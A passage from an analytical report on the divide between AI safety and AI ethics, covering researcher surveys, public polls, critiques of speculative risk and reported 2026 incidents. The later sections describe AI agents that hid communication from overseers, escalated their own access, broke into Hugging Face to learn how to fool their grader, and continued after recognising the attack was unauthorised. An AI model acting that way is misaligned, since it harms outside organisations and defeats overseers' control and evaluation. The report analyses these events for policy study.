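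*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways of dealing with the tension: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. The division of labour that British officials described in 2023 looks like compartmentalised coexistence.

Research seems to have divided in a similar way. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety and ethics as two largely parallel tracks. If they are right, both models of attention may be exaggerated, because researchers with different skills and funders can't easily take each other's resources or gain much from each other's publicity.

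### Versions that nobody has tested properly

Experiments have tested only the claim about public concern. They contradict its strong form, since brief exposure to headlines about existential risk does not make people much less worried about immediate harms. Grunewald's evidence on searches and grants counts against a sudden loss in 2023 but can't rule out a slower one. Other versions of the hypothesis have been tested even less.

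News coverage is an obvious gap in the evidence on crowding out. Hoes and Gilardi remark that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, citing a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins. That doesn't show what other coverage, if any, the alarming stories replaced. A better study would take a sudden event, such as Hinton's departure from Google, and check whether the same newspapers then ran fewer investigations of present harms than their earlier output would predict. There appears to be no published study of this kind.

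For research money, someone would need a funder's whole portfolio over several years, including the applications it rejected.

Legislatures can address both catastrophic risks and present harms. In 2025 California passed its frontier law, SB 53, and the first American state law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in the same session. These laws and the EU's AI Act show that frontier rules need not take up all the time a legislature has for AI, but we can't tell from them which other bills ran out of time. Researchers could use published transcripts of parliamentary debates to count the hours spent on each kind of risk.

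The strongest example of attention to catastrophic risk crowding out present harms is the change in the remit of Britain's AI Security Institute. The government's stated reason for dropping bias from the institute's work amounts to crowding out, but nobody has established how much that reason, rather than ministers' political motives, drove the decision.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect on careers either. Ahmed and colleagues describe a computer science student who goes into AI safety after joining a campus group. That student might otherwise have studied biased algorithms, but might instead have gone to work on targeted advertising, in which case research on present harms would not have lost a researcher.

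## What do AI researchers and the public worry about most?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines change people's worries, while surveys can show what those worries are. Critics of the frontier framing can cite a survey by Stilgoe and his colleagues at University College London (UCL), who asked AI researchers what worried them most. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk. But in another large survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5 per cent or more. The same people could give both answers, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about another risk.

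### The UCL survey

In June 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from about 165,000 who had recently published papers in AI and related fields. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. After a month they had 4,260 usable responses, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers. Just over three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China.

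O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3 per cent of those invited, finished it, and 4.3 per cent gave usable responses. Nobody knows whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't. If they do, the low rate does little harm, but the team assumes that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

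In the survey, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
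| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental damage | 1.3% |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1% |

The full list is longer, and existential risk came sixteenth on it.

### Is it really 3 per cent?

Four other categories are close to existential risk: alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Adding them brings the share to 12 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because one answer could count under several categories, and the shares in the full list add up to about 137 per cent. Some of these answers also had little to do with catastrophe. One person in the "advanced AI" category wrote only, "I think the most interesting one is AGI." Karanam, the main coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the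 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", since more people mentioned control or alignment.

A bigger problem for the critics is that malicious use, the category at the top of the list, probably covers both the fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus and the fear of ordinary scams. Karanam notes that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind, so we can't tell how many were thinking of a catastrophe. Frontier AI policy has dealt with weapons and cyberattacks from the start. The survey therefore suggests that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't show that few put catastrophic risk first.

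The shares in the table are also all small. If 3.4 per cent makes existential risk a minor concern, then bias is only slightly less minor at 4.5 per cent. About four people mentioned the lack of public participation, which is central to Stilgoe's own argument. He could rightly say that its importance doesn't depend on how many computer scientists think of it first, but so could people who worry about extinction. Researchers also only partly support the democratic argument. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that they tended to hold a deficit model of the public. They wanted the public to have a say in how AI is used, but less of one in how it is developed.

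Answers also depended on what people expected AI to become. About half the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 5 per cent of them worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Only 2 per cent of those who agreed named hype as a worry, compared with 10 per cent of those who disagreed. Some respondents who regarded a rogue AI as science fiction in 2024 may have changed their minds since the break-ins of 2026, but nobody has asked them again.

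### What happens when researchers give a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The researchers paid respondents, and about 15 per cent of the people they contacted took part. Everyone estimated how likely advanced AI was to turn out extremely badly, "e.g. human extinction". Most also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random.

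| What respondents estimated | Median answer | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Estimates vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, gives the mean for the second row as 16.2 per cent. A minority of very high estimates pulled the mean well above the median.

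The third row is odd because losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The doubled median exaggerates this inconsistency. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once half of them say 10 or more, and the share who did so differed by only four percentage points. The inconsistency is still a good reason not to read much into the exact figures.

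O'Donovan and colleagues go further and object to the whole approach. They argue that asking for a probability treats AI researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the answers are rough guesses and that governments have to act on guesses anyway. Even rough guesses can show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which has often been denied. She also checked whether worried people had skewed the result by being more likely to reply. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent. But she acknowledges that the wording combines extinction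 with severe disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to extinction.

The UCL team is right about false precision. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of the public gave estimates of AI extinction risk almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events. The team's complaint about leaving no room for other risks is less fair, because Grace and colleagues also asked about eleven troubling scenarios. The most common worry was the spread of false information, which 86 per cent of respondents called a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals ranked seventh, just behind bias, by the number of respondents who were extremely concerned.

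In both surveys, misinformation was near the top of respondents' concerns and extinction was well below it. Each team had a reason to emphasise its own headline finding, because funders concerned with existential risk paid for Grace's survey, and Responsible AI UK, which Stilgoe helped to lead, partly funded UCL's.

### How the same 100 people could give both results

Suppose 100 researchers answer both questions, and their answers fall into four groups.

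| Researchers | Chance they give to extinction or similar | What most worries them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | Hype, misinformation, unreliable systems |
| 23 | 5% | Jobs, bias, privacy |
| 35 | 10% | Malicious use, misuse, misinformation |
| 12 | 90% | Extinction (3 people); loss of control and similar dangers (9 people) |

The median answer is 5 per cent and the mean is just under 16 per cent. Fifty-three people say 5 per cent or less, and another 47 say at least 10 per cent. These figures are very close to the results for Grace's direct question. But only three people name extinction as their main worry, and only 12 name anything like it, which fits the UCL results.

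The 35 people in the third row gave consistent answers. A researcher can think that AI has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster some day and still worry more about the misinformation it is spreading now. Similarly, a homeowner who worries most about the heating bill can still believe that her house might burn down and have good reason to keep her fire insurance.

A real panel has since shown the same pattern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Each expert chose three main concerns from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent of the experts, and 24 per cent chose the centralisation of power. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so there was no strong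 favourite. Yet when the experts rated the risks they knew well, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

These estimates are less alarming than they sound, because a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died. People who volunteer for three rounds of questions about AI risk may also worry more than most. But the study confirms that counting people's main worries is a poor way to measure how dangerous they think something is.

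None of these questions is about what governments should do. Grace and colleagues came closer when they asked whether society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 70 per cent of respondents said yes. They defined that research broadly enough to include work on bias. Many respondents also thought it was an important problem that an advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, but they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

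### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, to explain why researchers' views are so varied. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that people one step away from a technology are more confident in it than either the people closest to it or those further away. Engineers who test a missile know how many assumptions the tests rely on, while officials one step away see the results but not the assumptions. People further away, or committed to a rival such as the bomber, have the most doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the line dips in the middle, which gives the idea its name.

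The welfare agency's fraud score could produce the same pattern. The statisticians who built it remember that a third of the records were incomplete. The managers who bought it know only a single accuracy figure and trust the score, while the families it flags don't trust it at all.

MacKenzie's graph combines closeness to the work with loyalty to the technology, but a person can have one without the other. An engineer who knows a missile well may want to cancel it. In AI, people who helped invent the technology have given some of the gravest warnings about it and some of the firmest reassurances.

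The UCL survey can't show whether there is a certainty trough in AI. The team says its results support the related idea that "distance lends enchantment", but the open question measured what people worried about, not how certain they were, and 4,000 people can disagree while each is sure of their own view. The survey also has no separate group of officials or investors who might be in the trough. Many respondents probably don't build the leading models, so they may themselves be a step away from frontier AI. The public are further away still, yet they were less enchanted than the researchers.

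### What experts on AI and society worry about

In autumn 2021, the sociologist Noortje Marres and other members of the Shaping AI project asked British specialists in AI and society to name the most important AI controversies of the previous ten years, including any that people had overlooked. Facial recognition came up most often, alongside corporate research culture, data and biased systems, according to the project's report, *Shifting AI controversies* (2023).

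In March 2023 about 35 people from science, government, industry, activism and the arts met in London to discuss five of the disputes. One was about COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics accused it of racial bias. Another was about the sharing of National Health Service patient data with Google DeepMind. In all five, people worried about how much power technology companies were gaining.

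Nearly a quarter of the AI researchers' answers in the UCL survey were about how people use AI, including malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The British specialists were often more concerned about who builds and owns the systems, and what data they take. Their concerns are much closer to the STS critique, but the team had asked people who study AI's effects on society, who were likely to list mostly social effects. The consultation also took place a year before ChatGPT was released. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) have since extended the consultation to France, Germany and Canada.

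### What the public worries about

When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms, they most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had picked the same three in an official survey in 2023. The two groups differed much more on benefits. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public.

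Most of the newest polling is American. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that more people viewed AI negatively than positively in all of them. The size of the gap depends on the wording. In a Pew survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, but 37 per cent chose the middle option.

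Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which was also the leading answer among UCL's researchers.

Earlier in September, a Politico poll found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). But *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that even people who want AI slowed down don't usually want it stopped. It also found optimism about scientific advances.

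The September polls followed a summer of AI break-ins, and some also followed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but those events can't fully explain the level of concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals after 2023 but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent, even though both groups could read the same news. Douglas and Wildavsky would have expected people's loyalties to affect which dangers they notice, although the figures don't show which group is judging this danger correctly.

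Jobs are the other major concern. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports that job loss was the main fear in an August survey. People seem to worry more about work in general than about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, though that was seven points higher than a year earlier. In a Chapman University poll about fears of every kind, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change (Marketplace, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, 2026).

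Polls like these record quick answers to questions someone else chose. They can show whether a worry is common, but not what people would give up to deal with it, which is one reason some critics prefer citizens' assemblies.

### What voters did in November 2026

After the American midterm elections on 3 November, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice. Only 1 per cent said AI, the lowest of all the options. Yet opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

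Voters choosing a member of Congress have to weigh AI against prices, health care and every other issue, while those voting on a data centre ballot measure decide only that question. Opposition also extended beyond the towns that held these votes, as exit polls found large majorities against building data centres in voters' own communities (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks the issue helped shape some important races, which is possible even if few voters nationally put it first.

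The voters' objections were mostly local. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution. In the UCL survey, at most 2.7 per cent of researchers had named environmental damage or energy and resource use as their main worry. A government that relied on AI researchers to tell it what mattered would have missed the issue Americans were readiest to vote on. This supports Stilgoe's argument for asking the public, but it also counts against using a survey of researchers as a corrective.

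The voters' concerns went beyond water and electricity. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek discussion that people felt the world was "less and less in their control", rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, linked this mood to an older distrust of technology companies, and thought executives' warnings about job losses and other dangers had made people more anxious. If he is right, warnings about AI's future effects may have strengthened opposition to what its developers are doing now.

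## Are catastrophic risks too speculative to guide policy?

Surveys show that many people fear an AI catastrophe, but critics think this fear is not a sound basis for policy. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the odds from past cases, and accounts of how one might happen rest on guesses about machines that don't exist yet. A government that acts on such guesses may pick the most frightening ones, and it will struggle to find out whether it chose badly.

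### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised this objection in *If and Then* (2007), during an earlier debate about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He noticed that ethicists often began a sentence with a technology that might be possible and ended it with a consequence that demanded attention now, dropping the doubt along the way. He thought it legitimate to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He objected to leaving out the "if", so that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is treated as already complicit in murder.

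One of Nordmann's examples was an argument about AI: if machines come to act more independently, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. He objected that such arguments require people to believe too easily in remote possibilities. He also thought that ethical concern is scarce, and that these arguments use it up when current developments need it. The second objection is an early form of the distraction hypothesis.

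In a footnote, Nordmann explains why he doesn't object to a similar warning about the climate, that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming continues. People used this warning to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it, and both questions can be investigated now. Much of frontier AI policy also addresses questions that can be investigated now. For example, an official who asks whether a current model can break out of a closed test environment is checking whether the "if" is coming true. Drafting rules for sharing the wealth of a superintelligent economy skips that step.

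Armin Grunwald, who also writes on the philosophy of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies if people make clear what knowledge it rests on, but he wouldn't call such speculation applied ethics.

### What 81 papers took for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers in Switzerland and Germany, looked for the assumptions behind academic work on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases and kept 81 of the 233 results. At least two of them read each paper to see how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and what economic and political conditions it assumed.

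Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable share expected machines to become conscious or self-aware without explaining how. The papers often gave dates or probabilities. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another gave a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI within a few years. Almost none discussed what such a machine would need to exist, such as chips, investors and governments willing to allow it. Bareis and colleagues suggest questions to ask of any such paper, including whether it shifts from today's AI to a vaguely defined superintelligence and whether its authors benefit from the attention.

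These questions are useful, and the missing conditions are a weakness, since a chip shortage or a change in the law could delay a predicted disaster by years. The point about consciousness matters less, because a system can do something its makers didn't want without being conscious.

The review's conclusion is harder to accept. Bareis and colleagues write that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible, but they then call them "wishful worries" that policymakers need not put first. Showing that many papers make bad arguments doesn't show that the catastrophes they describe won't happen. The sample also leaves out most of the forum posts, books and reports that argue for existential risk. The review's account of American politics is unreliable too. Bareis and colleagues credit Vice-President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen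 with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen treats regulators as an obstacle in his manifesto and Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety.

### Doubts from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk, welcome the study of human extinction as overdue. But in *Democratising Risk* (2024), they object to how the field's most influential writers study it.

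Cremer and Kemp's first complaint is about the definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to include anything that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential for desirable development, and he tied that potential to reaching the highest possible level of technology. By this standard, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technical progress are both existential catastrophes, though few people would regard them as equally bad. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what could kill people separately from the question of which distant futures are worth having.

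Cremer and Kemp also find the risk models crude. Climate scientists and disaster planners consider the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what effects the response might have. A flood, for example, kills fewer people when fewer live on the flood plain. Existential risk researchers have tended to list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. That question makes AI look especially dangerous because nobody can rule out every scenario in which it does, while climate change, which scientists understand much better, can seem less deadly. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that works this way "will end up writing science fiction".

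Their third target is expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome would be, multiplied by its probability. Bostrom supposed a 1 per cent chance that 10^54 people could exist in the future, which would make even a tiny reduction in extinction risk worth more than saving a billion people alive today. That result depends almost entirely on the 10^54 figure, which nobody can check.

Measures to prevent catastrophe could be dangerous too. Fear of sudden nuclear war gave the American president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and was used to justify a great expansion of official secrecy. Cremer and Kemp expect fear of extinction to be at least as good an excuse for emergency powers. They mention Bostrom's suggestion that some future technologies might require surveillance of everyone.

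This critique is stronger than the review of 81 papers, but most of it applies to longtermism rather than to frontier AI policy. A minister who worries that AI might help someone kill a million people alive today doesn't need a theory about the far future. Cremer and Kemp also don't want governments to ignore AI. They complain that the field too rarely considers bans and moratoriums, because many of its writers assume that nobody can stop a technology.

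### The larger the harm, the lower the bar

The best-known reply to the charge of speculation is a rule from safety management. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today.

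His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was 22 per cent on the engineers' estimate and 0.025 per cent on management's. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was far closer to the engineers' rough estimate than to the official figure.

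Price suggests holding AI to the standard of commercial aviation, which has about three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one for every ten million flights. He offers this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction.

For example, suppose a precaution uses money that a health service could have spent to save 100 lives. If the precaution is certain to prevent the disaster, it saves more lives on average than the health service would have when the probability of disaster is higher than 100 divided by the number of people the disaster would kill. If the precaution has only a one in ten chance of working, that threshold is ten times higher.

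| Deaths in the disaster | Probability needed if the precaution always works | Probability needed if it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | Certainty |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 8 million |

If the 5 per cent median in Grace and colleagues' survey is a thousand times too high, the risk is 1 in 20,000, which is still 400 times the 1 in 8 million in the last row. To ignore the danger, a critic has to be nearly certain that it isn't real, and poor evidence doesn't justify that certainty.

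However, the rule doesn't give extinction priority. When the welfare agency's fraud score wrongly stops payments to 20,000 families, the probability of harm is 100 per cent and the remedy takes about 18 caseworkers, so this case easily passes too. Price thinks governments should deal with both kinds of AI risk and calls the quarrel between the two sides an unnecessary distraction.

### Where STS scholars object

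The calculation needs a probability, and nobody has a sound one for a catastrophe without precedent. In Andy Stirling's terms, this is uncertainty or ignorance rather than risk. Small changes in method can also change the estimate greatly, so the wording of a questionnaire could settle the policy. Adding examples of rare events to a question cut the public's estimates almost a millionfold. If the researchers' 5 per cent estimate fell as much, it would be about 1 in 20 million, too low to justify a precaution that works one time in ten.

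Price replies that people often have to make do with rough, disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. The Challenger engineers had no large set of statistics either. This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for better numbers. But the engineers had designed the booster rockets and could point to particular seals and a forecast of freezing weather, whereas AI researchers disagree even about what the dangerous part would be.

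A large enough imaginary disaster could also justify any sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. Price considers the problem irrelevant to AI because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp answer that this sidesteps the problem, since it relies on the same doubtful estimates. They would set a minimum level of plausibility before any calculation begins.

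Another objection is that the table ignores who bears the losses. It treats all deaths alike and assumes that someone has already agreed to give up the 100 lives. The patients who lose treatment may not be the people who feel safer. If the precaution is surveillance, the police will probably watch some groups more than others. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the precaution itself causes a disaster, such as a government that never gives up its emergency powers. Anyone who applies Price's rule to AI should also apply it to this risk.

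Price is right about whether to take the danger seriously, but his rule is much less helpful in deciding what to do next. It is a good reason to take cheap, reversible steps, such as testing models and reporting incidents, but the case for drastic steps depends on estimates that don't deserve so much trust.

### What happened in 2026

When Nordmann and Price wrote, examples of AI systems escaping their makers' control came mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a real case.

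In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. It ran many copies as separate agents, and in many of the tasks they were not supposed to communicate or use the internet. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal system for storing software. Agents gradually turned the system into a message board and found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Their other repairs happened to clear it, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents had built another message board.

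The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By then the agents could produce answers without solving the tasks properly, but they expected the scoring system to notice, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

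Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 actions in the break-in between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

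The direct harm was modest, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents obtained some private data and internal credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached one database and five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. It also reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its released software. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

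Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

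In its safety framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model with critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked in late July whether the model qualified. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. The eleven-day pause in September was broader. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access, and says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

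### Rogue agents or a badly run laboratory?

These events can be read as confirming an old warning. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident (Toner, 2026). Theorists had argued for years that a system pursuing almost any goal would find it useful to gather access and resources. OpenAI reports that some of its agents did this, setting aside their own tasks to collect credentials and other things that might help the group. Some also noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but continued.

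This evidence has limits. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and they were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything. They were also far from a superintelligence with a plan, and got in each other's way. One posted on the message board that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

The other reading blames OpenAI. Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026) quotes the security specialist Cris Thomas, who points out that AI did not rent the servers, design the experiment or lower the guardrails: "Humans did that." After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as several "civilizations", critics complained that such language distracted from OpenAI's responsibility. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a columnist agreed with them about responsibility but thought the comparison helped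 ordinary readers understand why they should be alarmed.

The sociologist Charles Perrow provides the best theory for the organisational reading. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that a system is dangerous when its parts interact in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see, and when one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually. An extra safety device may not help, because it adds another part that can interact with the rest.

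That August, the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applied Perrow's term to the case, and much of the case fits. A system for storing software became both a message board and a route to the internet. A repair then erased the message board before the people in charge understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, in a separate test, another OpenAI model found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to give itself administrator access. The September pause also followed a new case of unintended internet access, two months after OpenAI began strengthening its defences.

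Perrow's theory fits less well in two respects. First, these agents searched for a way round the safety system, which a stuck valve in a nuclear plant doesn't do. Second, some of the failures were more ordinary than the theory requires. OpenAI had seen signs in May and restarted the tests in July. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside researchers began to test its defences. Perrow did not count every disaster as a normal accident. He thought Challenger was lost because managers had the power to overrule their engineers.

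Platformer sensibly accepts both readings, since a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. Its columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, adds that OpenAI had left the agents unattended for days. We have to look at how OpenAI trained the agents to explain why they attacked Hugging Face, and at how it ran its laboratory to explain why nobody stopped them for so long.

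Some critics favour the organisational reading because it makes the danger sound less exotic, but Perrow's theory isn't reassuring. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he believed no organisation could run them safely enough. Someone who applies his argument to frontier AI may want stricter limits than people who hope to solve the problem by training better-behaved models.

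### How "mostly imaginary" has aged

In October 2023, Stilgoe called risks including cyberattacks and loss of control "mostly imaginary". Less than three years later, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face that nobody had ordered, without the company's knowledge. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about the incident in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

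It is now wrong, then, to call loss of control "mostly imaginary". That wasn't a safe claim in 2023 either, because the lack of past cases showed only that the models of the time were weak. People used to dismiss AI risk by saying that it would take a magical increase in money and computing power, as Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls, but companies then raised the money by ordinary means.

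Getting from a break-in at one company to human extinction would take many more steps, and nothing in 2026 showed that a model could complete them. People who predicted such a break-in deserve more credibility on the later steps, but not complete trust, because many of them disagree about what comes next. O'Donovan and colleagues' word "speculative" is still fair for extinction, but it no longer describes everything that frontier AI policy is meant to prevent.

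The incidents also make it harder to separate speculative harms from present ones, because an AI model that breaks into a company is doing present harm. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats cybercrime and child safety as parts of one problem, which is that companies release AI first and fix it later. He expects more such incidents.

### A normal technology, even if it can do research

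Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor carefully defended scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they meant, unlike Perrow, that they expected AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They also thought familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and strict limits on access could keep AI under control even if its makers never perfected its goals.

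Narayanan and Kapoor define "speculative" more exactly than most critics do. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true probability is zero and more observation could settle the matter. When astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth, that risk was speculative, and further measurements ruled the impact out. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because nobody doubts that it could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing the wrong goal, speculative like the asteroid. Unlike the asteroid measurements, however, observations in 2026 strengthened the case that the risk is real. They showed that misaligned agents can escape and attack a real company, though not that such agents can cause a catastrophe.

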